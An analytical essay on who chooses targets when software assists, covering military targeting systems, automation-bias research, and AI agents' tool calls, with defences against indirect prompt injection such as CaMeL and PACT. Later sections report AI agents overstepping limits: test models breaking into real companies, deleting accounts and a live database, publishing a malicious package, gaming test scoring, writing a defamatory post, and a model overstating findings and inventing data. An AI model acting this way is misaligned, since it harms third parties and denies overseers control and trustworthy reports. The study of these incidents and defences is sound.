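Habsora, Hebrew for "the Gospel", mainly recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said that it produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, whereas intelligence staff had previously produced about 50 a year. Targets produced faster aren't necessarily worse, but commanders who want to use the extra ones must either add many more reviewers or spend much less time on each review.

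In April 2024, +972 reported that Lavender gave people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. Six officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war, and that the army approved its wide use after a check of several hundred cases found it was right about 90 per cent of the time. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to make sure the target was male.

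At that rate, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. If the 90 per cent figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it weren't militants. Checking that each target was a man would catch only the women marked in error and miss every man the software had confused with someone else. The reported figures don't show how many of the 37,000 the army attacked.

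The army denied using an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It called the software a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently to check that it met the legal definitions and the army's own rules. The army's account of what analysts were supposed to do and the officers' account of what happened in practice could both be accurate. Records of how long reviews took and how many names reviewers rejected would do much to settle the matter, but the army doesn't seem to have published any.

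The time pressure also had a different source. A ship's crew has five seconds because a missile is approaching, but there is usually no such deadline for attacking a suspected militant asleep at home. If the review took 20 seconds, that was because the army had decided how many people to process and how many reviewers to assign. The reply defending automatic guns on ships therefore does little to justify such short reviews.

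### Claude and the strikes on Iran

The Washington Post reported in March 2026 that US forces had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, in their campaign against Iran. Claude ran inside the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that combines satellite images and other intelligence. According to the newspaper's sources, the combined system had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the region, said that people always made the final decisions about what to shoot and when, and that AI tools had cut some work from hours or days to seconds.

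Cooper's statement and the newspaper's report can both be true, since a person can have the final say on targets that software suggested. But public accounts don't seem to include how long the reviewers had, what evidence they saw besides the recommendation, or how many suggestions they refused. Without those details, we can't tell whether the reviewers were choosing targets or mostly passing along the software's suggestions.

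It is also unclear which part of the system did what. A language model might have ranked sites that human analysts had already identified, or only summarised the results of other software. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, warn that criticism of one military system often doesn't apply to another, and urge people to specify which one they mean. Their advice is useful here because finding a building in an image, deciding that it is a headquarters and putting it at the top of a list are separate contributions to selecting a target.

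### What a rule about weapons misses

The Geneva group's definition of autonomous weapons doesn't cover Habsora, Lavender or Claude, because they don't engage targets and a person intervenes before the attack. Under US policy, a bomb that a pilot drops on a building suggested by software is an ordinary bomb.

Sari defends the distinction between weapons and software that informs a decision. He argues that because such software isn't a weapon, the legal rules on weapons don't apply to it in the same way, although the people who use it still have to verify their targets. But he expects autonomous weapons to do only the last few tasks in targeting, whereas software at headquarters can do much more to narrow down the possible targets. A rule limited to weapons could therefore apply to a missile that picks one of three ships, but not to a program that picks several hundred names out of two million.

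A defender of approval could say that commanders have always worked from lists that somebody else prepared. NATO's joint force commander doesn't examine all sixty vessels in a strait before approving the three on the final list. This is a good point, so choosing can't require seeing every candidate. A reviewer who properly examines one nominated building can still choose whether anyone attacks it, even if software has excluded other buildings from consideration. But the commander can question the analysts about their evidence, and quality control and legal reviewers have already had a chance to reject each ship. If software replaces those stages, whoever gives the final approval has to do all of that checking.

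### How readily people overrule a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, or to miss things because the machine didn't flag them. Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested this in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants in a simulated drone mission briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilian allies. They then saw one again without its mark, identified it as an enemy or ally, and heard a robot agree or disagree before deciding whether to fire. The robot's advice was random. When it disagreed, participants changed their minds more than half the time, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50.

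These were members of the public playing a game with blurry memories of the images, so the exact figures may not apply to trained officers. But expertise doesn't remove the problem. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) asked 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, to diagnose six written cases with advice from a language model available. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors were free to ignore the advice, but they scored about 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for the others. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* also finds that a system's interface can contribute to the bias even among highly trained users such as pilots, and treats the contrast between Patriot and Aegis as a matter of organisational policy.

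The effort needed to disagree also affects what people approve. Jacob Beck, Stephanie Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they rejected a suggestion accepted more wrong ones. Military reviewers may likewise approve more wrong targets if approval takes one click but refusal requires a written justification.

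People do not always defer to machines. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust the algorithm slightly, while those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to over-rely on it. The crew of the *Vincennes* relied too little on Aegis, reporting altitudes that contradicted its correct data.

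An armed force could measure this tendency in its own staff by adding known errors to a list of nominations during training. Suppose the software nominates 1,000 targets, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. If reviewers approve all the right ones and 90 of the wrong ones, about 91 per cent of the approved targets are right, compared with 90 per cent for the software alone. If they instead reject 80 of the wrong ones, the figure rises to about 98 per cent. A person approved every target in both cases, but in the first case the approvals depended little on whether the target was the right one.

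### A test for approval

A reasonable test is whether the person could have known enough about this particular object, and had enough time, to choose otherwise. The person needs some evidence beyond the machine's label, since they can't catch a mistaken label by rereading it. They must also understand that the next step will cause an attack, and be able to prevent it.

An officer who has ten minutes and a clear video but approves the target without looking has still chosen it, though carelessly, because the officer could have looked. If that didn't count as choosing, people could avoid responsibility by not paying attention.

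| Case | What the person did | Time to decide | Could the person have chosen otherwise on good grounds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Switched it on earlier | About five seconds once a missile is in range | Not for a particular object |
| Iran Air 655 | Ordered the launch | Under five minutes | Yes, since the ship had the correct altitude, though the crew reported it wrongly |
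| Tornado | Launched at a contact the system had labelled | About one minute | Doubtful, given the missing codes and communications |
| F/A-18 | Ordered the launchers to ready | Short | No, if Hawley is right that the officer didn't realise the order would fire them |
| Lavender, as the officers described it | Approved a name | About 20 seconds | No, if checking the target's sex was the main safeguard |

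The Tornado is the hardest of these cases. The crew could easily have waited, and waiting would probably have saved the aircraft. But they believed that waiting meant letting a missile hit them, and they had little evidence otherwise. It seems that they chose to fire at that contact, but that their choice did very little to determine whether Patriot attacked a missile or a friendly jet.

The test also has no exact threshold, because the time and evidence a reviewer needs depend on the target. A reviewer needs less of both for an isolated radar station than for a block of flats.

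When approval fails the test, somebody has usually still made a more general choice. If officers approve nearly every man whom the software scores above a certain number, the people who set that number have chosen a description, and the software finds whoever fits it. The army is then carrying out an order to attack *any of this kind here*, even though the reviewer appears to be giving an order to attack *this one*.

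## What target selection means for a software agent

The last of the four disputed questions is whether the line between making a choice and carrying one out applies to AI agents. The US Department of Defense doesn't extend its own test that far, since its 2023 directive excludes systems that aren't weapons and autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities. A program that searches an enemy network for computers to disable therefore needs no senior review under the directive, even if no person picked the computers. But the exclusion only determines which rules cover the program. It doesn't settle whether a person or the program chose the computers.

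The tests transfer fairly easily to software agents. Suppose a user tells an agent to delete anything they haven't opened for a year, and it deletes their wedding photographs. By the US test, the user didn't select the photographs, because they never picked out those files. The ICRC's test gives the same answer, because a comparison between a stored date and a cut-off determined which files were deleted. On the permissive view, the user chose the photographs by setting the cut-off. Sari would presumably hold that the user chose the category and left the agent to find the files in it.

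The distinction still matters for software agents, even though nobody has died and the user can reverse many deletions, including that of the photographs, with a backup. A backup can't reverse a payment to a stranger or the sending of a confidential contract to a competitor, and the user will still want to know whether the mistake was theirs or the agent's. A more serious doubt about applying the distinction to software is whether software has targets in the sense that missiles do.

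### Which arguments are targets

In a tool call, the operation is the action and the arguments are roughly the targets, though some arguments only specify how the action is done. For example, a call that sends an email has arguments for the recipient, attachment, subject line and body. If the agent changes the recipient, it acts on a different person, whereas changing the body only alters how it acts on the same person.

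*Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) calls an argument "authority-bearing" if a different value could change whom or what the call reaches, or the authority the call runs with. It includes recipients, attachments, file paths and meeting participants in this class, and treats subject lines and message bodies as content. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides arguments into six roles, including target, content, command and selector.

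A selector is the closest thing in software to a weapon's target profile. To clear out old files, an agent can read the dates and make 300 calls that each name one file, or it can make a single call to delete every file last opened before a certain date and let the file system find the matches. Both methods delete the same files, but the 300 calls leave a list of names in the log, while the single call may leave only the rule. An investigator would then need a copy of the folder as it was before the deletion to work out which files the agent deleted. The targets of a command are even harder to work out, because an agent that can run commands can put a whole program into one argument, with operations and targets of its own.

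### Where a value comes from

An argument in a tool call can come from the user's own words, a search based on the user's description, a document or web page, or a subgoal the agent set for itself. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, treats the argument's origin as a safety matter because a legitimate tool can do harm if its arguments come from an untrusted source. A record of that origin is also evidence about who chose the target.

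To choose a target, a person has to pick an object for a particular operation. So even in the simplest case, where the agent copies an address that the user typed, the user may not have chosen the target. Suppose a user asks an agent to copy the totals from a budget file into a report, and the agent overwrites the budget. The user named the file, but only as something to read. Ameur and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own prototype, which can accept a path as user-provided even if the request mentions it only as a source.

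When the agent looks up a target, whether it makes a choice depends on how many things fit the user's description. "My manager" normally fits one person, so an agent with an accurate staff directory finds the person the user meant. If the user asks it to message "someone in legal", eleven people may fit, and the agent then chooses which of them gets the message.

A document can also supply the target, sometimes with the user's approval. Someone who tells an agent to pay the attached invoice has picked the invoice, but the supplier wrote the account number on it. If a fraudster has altered the number, the money goes to an account the fraudster chose. Attackers can also plant text in a web page for an agent to read, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. Decoys are a rough counterpart in weapons, but someone who builds a decoy has to imitate the target's signal, whereas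 someone who plants text can write down the address where they want the agent to send the file.

An agent told to get a contract signed may decide that the client's deputy could sign it, and look up the deputy's address in a directory. Even if the directory is reliable, the agent itself chose whose address to look up.

A value can have more than one origin. When a value is made from two others, the system that Fan and colleagues built records both sources and assigns the new value the lower of their trust levels. If an agent joins a folder name from the user to a file name from a web page, the resulting path counts as no more trustworthy than the web page.

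### One assistant and four orders

Suppose an assistant can read and send a user's mail, and can read, edit and delete the user's files. The user is renewing a contract with a client called Dana, and keeps twelve documents about it in one folder. The user could give any of these orders:

| Order | Who fixed the operation | Who fixed the category of file | Who fixed the particular file | Who fixed the recipient |
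|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Send this file to Dana" | User | User | User | User |
| "Send Dana one of the three drafts I starred" | User | User | Assistant | User |
| "Send Dana anything in the folder that mentions the new price" | User | User | Assistant, by applying the description | User |
| "Get the renewal signed by Friday" | Assistant | Assistant | Assistant | Assistant |

With the third order, the assistant has to read all twelve documents and judge which ones mention the price. If a colleague adds a thirteenth while the assistant is working, it may send that one to Dana too, although the user has never seen it. The fourth order doesn't require an email. The assistant might send a draft, remind a colleague to approve it, or edit out the clause that Dana disliked.

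The last column shows that a single call can have two targets chosen by different parties, which rarely happens with missiles. In the third order, the user picked Dana but not the documents, so "Who selected the target?" has different answers for the recipient and the attachment.

### A compiler that overwrote the billing records

Computer security has an older version of this problem. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use, so the staff had given it permission to write files in its home directory, which also held the company's billing file. A customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging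 output, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

The compiler arguably didn't select the billing file, since the customer named it and the compiler did as instructed. The problem was that the compiler had the right to write to that file and the customer didn't. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources and no way to keep the two separate.

An AI agent with access to someone's mail may also read text written by strangers, such as a web page with an instruction to forward a contract to a certain address. If the agent obeys, it carries out a human's choice of target, but that human is an attacker. So it isn't enough that a person picked the target. The US definition of a semi-autonomous weapon avoids this problem because it requires an operator to pick the target, and armies generally know who their operators are.

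Tymshare first let the compiler specify which of its two authorities it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, unforgeable references that both identify an object and give permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing its name, and couldn't give it one for the billing file without already having one. Phones do something similar when a user taps a photo to give an app access to that photo alone.

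This works well for *this one* and *one of these*, since the user can hand over one file or three. It works less well for *any of this kind here*, because the user doesn't yet know which files they are authorising and has to hand over the whole folder.

### Checking values before the agent acts

Debenedetti and colleagues applied these ideas to AI agents in 2025 with a design called CaMeL. One language model reads the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads mail, files and web pages but can't call any tools. The software that runs the program records where each value came from and checks that record against a security policy before every tool call.

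Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Dana the document she requested at the last meeting. Under CaMeL, nothing in the meeting notes can add a step to the program. But the notes still supply the document's name, so someone who tampered with them could get the program to send a different file. The design therefore has to track values as well as steps.

Fan and colleagues class CaMeL among defences that judge a tool call as a whole, though it does label individual values. Their own monitor, PACT, applies a separate rule to each argument. If a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to their boss, the page may supply the body of the email but not the recipient. They tested PACT with five models on AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks that includes planted attacks. With the three strongest models, PACT stopped every attack, but the agents completed only 38 to 46 per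 cent of the tasks. CaMeL's completion rate was 8 to 16 percentage points lower at the same level of security. Much of the remaining difficulty is in working out what each argument does and where its value came from. On 20 real tools, the automatic version of PACT identified the role correctly 87 per cent of the time and the origin 77 per cent.

Even a perfect record of where information came from may not reveal that an agent chose the wrong target. Ameur and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to send a quarterly summary to their manager, but the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. There was no attack, and the directory is a trusted source, but the user didn't ask the agent to send the summary to the legal team.

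The researchers built 50 such cases. A check on origins alone let all 50 through, while their own checker, which also compared each target with the user's request, stopped them all. A simplified imitation of CaMeL that they wrote for comparison also stopped all 50, but it rejected 16 of 50 legitimate requests because it required each target's exact name to appear in the request. Their checker avoided this problem by using a hand-made directory that linked phrases like "my manager" to addresses.

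These results make the checker look slightly better than it is, because the researchers gave it a correct statement of what the user wanted. When a language model had to work this out for the main set of tests, no decision changed, but the researchers caution that those tests did little to challenge that step. The method also needs a particular object to compare with. If a user asks for "anything in the folder that mentions the new price", they have no list of files in mind. A checker could confirm that a document came from the right folder, but it would have to read the document to judge whether it mentions the new price.

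### Limiting operations and limiting objects

A permission sets the outer limit of what an agent can do, whatever the user has asked for. In *Overlaying Governance*, a June 2026 paper, Huawei researchers Ibrahim and Li point out that scope can refer to an action, such as deleting a document; a resource, such as medical data; or a combination, such as editing a budget report. They think it is difficult to constrain everything an agent might do and easier to constrain what it can reach, partly because agents can come up with actions that nobody thought to list.

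In Dana's case, the assistant could have permission to read files and send mail, permission to use only certain files and contacts, or both. Here is what each would allow if the user made it as tight as the order permits:

| Order | Operations only | Objects only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Send this file to Dana" | Send any file to anyone | Send, edit or delete that file | Send that file to Dana |
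| "Send Dana one of the three drafts I starred" | Send any file to anyone | Send, edit or delete any of the three | Send Dana any or all of the three |
| "Send Dana anything in the folder that mentions the new price" | Send any file to anyone | Send, edit or delete anything in the folder | Send Dana anything in the folder, whatever it mentions |
| "Get the renewal signed by Friday" | Send any file to anyone, but not edit the contract | Do anything with the listed files and people, but not contact the deputy | Use only the methods and objects that the user foresaw |

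A permission can match everything in the order except what the assistant writes in the message, but only in the first row. In the second and third rows, the permission leaves the assistant room to send too much. In the fourth, the user has to guess in advance how the assistant will get the contract signed, and a narrow permission may stop it from doing the job.

Ibrahim and Li have a good case for starting with objects. Files already have owners and sit in folders, so an agent can inherit limits that people have set for each other. In their design, an agent can open a document only if someone with access has delegated it, directly or through other agents, and the agent is working in the part of the organisation the document belongs to. If the delegation expires after an hour, so does the access. But the table shows that limiting objects isn't enough, because an assistant confined to the right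 folder can still delete what is in it. Their design partly addresses this by separating permission to view from permission to edit. Limits on objects also fit email less naturally, because a new client may write from an address that nobody has listed.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind want permissions to specify both the target and the action, for example by letting an agent read certain rows of a database but not change them. They say an agent that delegates a subtask should pass on only the access that the subtask needs. They also want whoever assigns a task to state how much autonomy the agent has. They distinguish "atomic execution", in which an agent follows strict specifications for a narrow task, from "open-ended delegation", in which it may break up an objective and pursue its own subgoals.

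The first and last orders to Dana's assistant fit these two labels well. The third would presumably count as atomic execution because the task is narrow and the instruction fairly strict, even though the user didn't pick the files. The labels therefore draw the line where the permissive view does, between *any of this kind here* and *bring about this result*. That line may be right for deciding how closely to monitor an agent's planning, but it is a poor guide to whether anyone has looked at the files the agent sends.

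### What people delegate and what they complain about

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each person read nine of 45 scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life, and rated how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task), travel averaged 2.40 and communication 2.37, while mental health and emotional support averaged 1.51. Of the 2,601 ratings, 15 per cent were for handing over the entire task and 16 per cent for handing over none of it.

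Some of the written answers show who people wanted to pick the flight or the recipient, which the ratings don't. One participant wanted the AI to find and coordinate appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Here the AI proposes a slot and the person accepts or refuses it. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want an AI to do much of the work while they keep the final say.

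They state this conclusion more firmly than their figures justify. Of the 2,156 written answers they could classify, 48 per cent asked the AI to carry out the task itself, and only 8.8 per cent explicitly reserved review, approval, choice or a similar power for the person. Some people may have taken approval for granted, so the share who wanted such a power could well be higher. The scenarios were also hypothetical, and most participants knew AI systems well.

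*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) collected 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. With the help of a language model, the researchers found 4,367 posts describing an agent that had handled a task in a way its user didn't expect. They sorted the 6,623 separate failures in these posts into 23 categories.

The categories don't separate wrong objects from wrong methods, but some mostly describe one or the other. In "instruction violation", an agent ignores an explicit requirement about how to work, such as running tests first. In "execution deviation", it departs from the expected procedure. Both describe wrong methods, and together they make up about 25 per cent of the total. The categories that best fit wrong objects are "unsanctioned scope expansion", which includes changing files outside the task, and "exposure of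 information", which includes sending data to the wrong party. Together they make up about 10 per cent, but some of those cases involve wrong operations instead, such as installing software that nobody asked for.

The Reddit posts don't show that agents usually get the object right. Nearly three-quarters of the posts describing failures came from three communities focused on coding, and people post about what annoys them. When Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users which failures they had met, the answers didn't correlate with how often each category appeared on Reddit. The researchers also left out cases where an agent wasn't capable enough, which may have removed some in which it mistook one file for a similar one. The users' ratings may be more informative, because the failures they considered most serious tended to be those they expected to be hardest to notice. A user can usually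 see that an agent is stuck in a loop, but may not learn for weeks that it changed a file in another folder.

### Where agents differ from missiles

A missile doesn't create the ship it hits, but an agent constantly creates things it may later act on, such as drafts, calendar entries and temporary files. If it deletes a temporary file it made ten minutes earlier, hardly anyone would object, even though the user didn't pick that file and probably never knew it existed. A rule that agents may delete only what the user has picked would therefore be too strict. An exception for things the agent made itself seems reasonable, as long as nobody else has started to rely on them.

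An agent also acts on objects while it searches for its target. It has to open documents to find the right ones, whereas a seeker mostly finds ships by sensing them, which does little to the ships. To learn which of Dana's twelve documents mention the new price, the assistant has to read them all, and one might be a private note about Dana's health. The user ordered the assistant to send some of the documents, but it is less clear that the user chose to have all of them read.

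Agents also act far more often. Picking the right object 99.9 per cent of the time would be excellent for a single missile, but an agent with that accuracy has about a 33 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in 400 calls, if its errors are independent. But mistakes in software are often easier to undo. One user in Mittal and colleagues' study described listing every change an agent had made to some code, discarding them all and redoing the fix by hand. Tomašev and colleagues accordingly want stricter limits on irreversible tasks, such as deleting a database or sending an external email, than on reversible ones, such as drafting an email.

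Perhaps the most important difference is that an agent can usually stop and ask. A sailor with five seconds to stop a missile has good reason to let the gun choose, but an assistant that finds two Henderson contracts usually has time to ask which one the user meant. Ameur and colleagues tested the value of asking on 30 legitimate requests and 30 attacks involving network addresses. When their checker blocked every address it couldn't resolve, it stopped all the attacks but carried out only 14 of the legitimate requests. When it referred the unresolved cases to the user instead, it still stopped every attack and carried out 28 of the legitimate requests. However, they assumed that the user always answered correctly, which is optimistic because people readily approve what a machine proposes.

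Users seem to mind unnecessary questions less than an agent's failure to ask necessary ones. Participants in Mittal and colleagues' study gave needless requests for permission an average severity of 1.9 out of 5, among the lowest of the 23 categories. They rated failing to ask before a consequential step as relatively serious and hard to notice. However, only 14 to 17 people rated each category, and people who get hundreds of requests in an afternoon might find needless ones more serious.

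The agent can ask fewer questions by asking only when the user's words don't settle which object to act on. If there are two Henderson contracts, it can show both and let the user pick, so that the user chooses a specific contract instead of only describing one. Before deleting 4,000 old files, it can show the user the whole list, but a user who approves the list without reading it has chosen little more than the cut-off date.

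## Cases in which AI agents acted on chosen and unchosen objects

Dana's contract and the two Henderson files are invented, so there is no doubt about what the user wanted. With real agents, someone has to infer this afterwards from logs, the agent's written reasoning and accounts from people who may have reasons to play down their part. A few cases from 2025 and 2026 are documented well enough to attempt this.

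### About thirty organisations

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to try to break into the computer networks of roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded with a handful of them. Anthropic discovered the campaign in mid-September 2025. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

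The operators began each campaign by entering a target. Claude then explored that organisation's systems, sometimes listing hundreds of services, and identified the most valuable ones. Inside the networks it entered, Claude worked out which stolen credentials opened which systems and sorted the data by intelligence value. People approved the move from exploring a network to attacking it, the use of stolen credentials on particularly sensitive systems, and the final choice of data to take.

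The 80 to 90 per cent figure estimates effort, so it doesn't show who chose what. Entering a company's name determines which company is harmed but takes only seconds, far less than the hours that can go into work that determines very little, such as cataloguing its servers.

Whether Claude selected targets in this intrusion depends on whether "target" means the company or a particular database. The operators selected the company, and Claude carried out their choice. But Claude found the database and judged it worth opening, and the operators may not have known it existed.

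One reply is that a database is only part of a company, as an engine room is part of a cruiser, and nobody would say a missile had selected a target by hitting the engine room instead of the hangar. But an officer who wants to sink a cruiser rarely has a reason to spare the hangar, whereas a company's databases may hold the records of thousands of customers, each of whom suffers separately. The law of war limits how broadly a target can be described. Additional Protocol I forbids a bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single objective, so a commander can't cover them all by naming the town as the target.

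It therefore makes sense to describe targets at a level where somebody could have a reason to hit one and spare another. At that level, the operators selected the organisations, and Claude selected many of the machines, accounts and records inside them.

The operators' order was closer to *any of this kind here* than to *one of these*. They named the companies, so a server at any other company would have been the wrong target. But they couldn't have listed everything inside those companies, and a server installed the next day would have counted too. Even on the permissive view, it is hard to attribute every choice to the operators, because they left Claude to judge which data was valuable without detailed direction, and two capable agents might reasonably have opened different databases.

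The approvals also gave the operators less control over these choices than they might seem to. In Anthropic's example of a database operation, Claude works for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. By the time the person reviews the results, Claude has already read and downloaded the account records. The reviewer can still decide which data the group finally takes, but not whose records Claude opens. The reviewer also depends on Claude's report. Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data, so a reviewer who didn't check the report would have had little basis for refusing anything.

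### Tests that reached real organisations

In 2026 Anthropic found that Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three incidents in July. In September, Anthropic published an alignment assessment that added a fourth, from January.

Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, which gives the model a fictional scenario, a target machine and the task of retrieving a hidden piece of data, the flag. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were in scope, so each model had an assigned target but no stated limit on where it could look for the flag.

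Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions on the right target without success, then looked for anything else belonging to the company. It found a real company with a nearly identical name, downloaded user data and deleted an account. It attacked the same real company in three other runs. The model mistook the real company for the fictional one, but it had first widened the search itself, from one machine to the whole fictional company.

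In its reasoning, Opus 4.7 described the company's website as real, with real users, but it took the shared name and its ability to reach the site as signs that the company was part of the exercise. To find out what would have stopped it, Anthropic re-ran the model from points in the transcript, changing one thing each time. A registration record showing that the company was years old made almost no difference. A notice that access was not permitted cut the share of re-runs in which the model acted against the company from about 69 per cent to 23 per cent, and a note from the operator cut it to zero. So the model had recognised that the company was real but overlooked the lack of permission.

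An internal research model lost its assigned target when the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. While looking for it, the model reached the internet and, after reasoning at length, concluded that it was in a sealed replica. It then assumed neighbouring machines were other competitors' targets and broke into a real company's systems. Even if it had been right about those machines, they weren't its assigned target, so it had added one. The model stopped when it recognised that the company was real, but when Anthropic re-ran it from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time.

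An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also lost its target when it accidentally made the machine unreachable. Its command to abandon the task didn't work, and it tried to give up seven more times during the run. It eventually entered a third party's machine and read one person's personal information. Only 1 per cent of its reasoning passages mentioned that it might be attacking someone unconnected with the exercise.

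A working way to stop might have prevented both intrusions. When Anthropic re-ran the research model with permission to end a broken task without penalty, the model ended the task every time, within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

The Claude Mythos 5 incident is harder to classify because the model affected several outsiders in different ways. The model was assigned to break into a fictional company. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository where most Python programmers get their software, and waited for the company to install it. Anthropic isn't sure whether the exercise's designers intended this route. If they did, the model mistook the real PyPI for a simulated one; otherwise, it added PyPI as a means to its assigned goal.

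Fifteen outside systems then installed the package. Apparently, all of them belonged to security firms that check new software. The model hadn't picked any of them, and as with a mine, the victims' own actions set off the attack. One firm's system exposed credentials that the model used to enter the firm's database. According to Anthropic's July account, the model hadn't known the firm existed when it published the package. But when it entered the database, it was acting on a particular firm that nobody had assigned to it.

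Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate instances of the model, which judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such evidence in only three cases, about 1 per cent of its actions. The gap was smaller for the research model, which treated 31 per cent of the evidence as real while deciding, while separate instances judging each piece out of context treated 66 per cent as real.

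Signs of a real system, shown just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, raised the share of re-runs in which it acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11 per cent to 88 per cent. But it went ahead in about 45 per cent of re-runs with or without those signs. It gave up its original route only when a message stated outright that the system was on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated alternative.

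| Model | Assigned target | What it entered or used | Misidentified or added | Evidence it discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | A fictional company's chat application | A real company with a nearly identical name | Misidentified, after widening the search | The lack of permission to attack a company it knew was real |
| Internal research model | A machine that had shut down | A real company's systems nearby on the network | Added | Genuine security certificates and other signs of the real internet |
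| Early Opus 4.6 | A machine it had made unreachable | A third party's machine | Added | Its own remarks that the hosts might be unrelated |
| Mythos 5 | A fictional company | PyPI and a security firm's database | PyPI unclear, the firm added | Real internet domains, and outside scanners installing its package |

In July, Anthropic blamed the incidents mainly on the test set-up and the models' false belief that everything was simulated. By September, it thought the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing. This change matters a great deal for judging how the models behaved, but less for working out who chose the targets, because even if everything had been simulated, the security firm wouldn't have been the company that Mythos 5 had orders to attack.

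According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the outside evaluator METR, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They did so mainly to learn how their test was scored, a goal nobody had assigned them.

### Deleting what nobody asked to delete

Opus 4.7 deleted an account that belonged to the wrong company. Its task was to read a name, so deleting an account would have been outside the task even at the right company. The model listed the deletion among the things it shouldn't have done when Anthropic later questioned it about its permission.

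Something similar happened in ordinary use in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By his account, the agent deleted the project's live database, although he had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and called it unacceptable. Lemkin recovered the data.

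In the case of the wedding photographs, the user had asked for old files to be deleted, and the photographs were old. Lemkin's instructions didn't describe anything to delete, so neither the deletion nor its target came from him. The database belonged to his own project, so the agent hadn't confused it with someone else's property. The agent's aim is less clear. It said afterwards that it had panicked, but that is weak evidence, because Anthropic found that its models' answers to questions about their own actions varied with the wording of the question.

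### The post about a software maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a code change to Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected the change. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written, which accused Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026). According to 404 Media, the post named him and accused him of "gatekeeping".

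In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explained that Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code contributions, and that he had set this task aside to help beginners learn. The agent correctly identified him as the person who had rejected its code, but it is uncertain whether a person had told it to attack him.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog often about its work. When the agent reported other people's comments, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before the agent published it. In one line of the statement, the operator literally admits to telling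 the agent what to say, but the context suggests that the operator left out a "not".

Shambaugh also examined the agent's public activity on GitHub, where it submitted its code, and found that it had published the post eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of activity that continued day and night. This is good evidence that software was running the account, but the operator could have sent it a message during those hours. The agent wrote that it had received guidance only after the incident, but its account is weak evidence because the same comment said that it had deployed itself and supplied its own guidance.

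Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without the operator directing or approving the post, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was posing as an agent. These are one person's estimates, though Shambaugh had examined the records closely. The operator's messages to the agent would settle much of the question, but the public evidence is mainly the GitHub activity and the operator's own statement.

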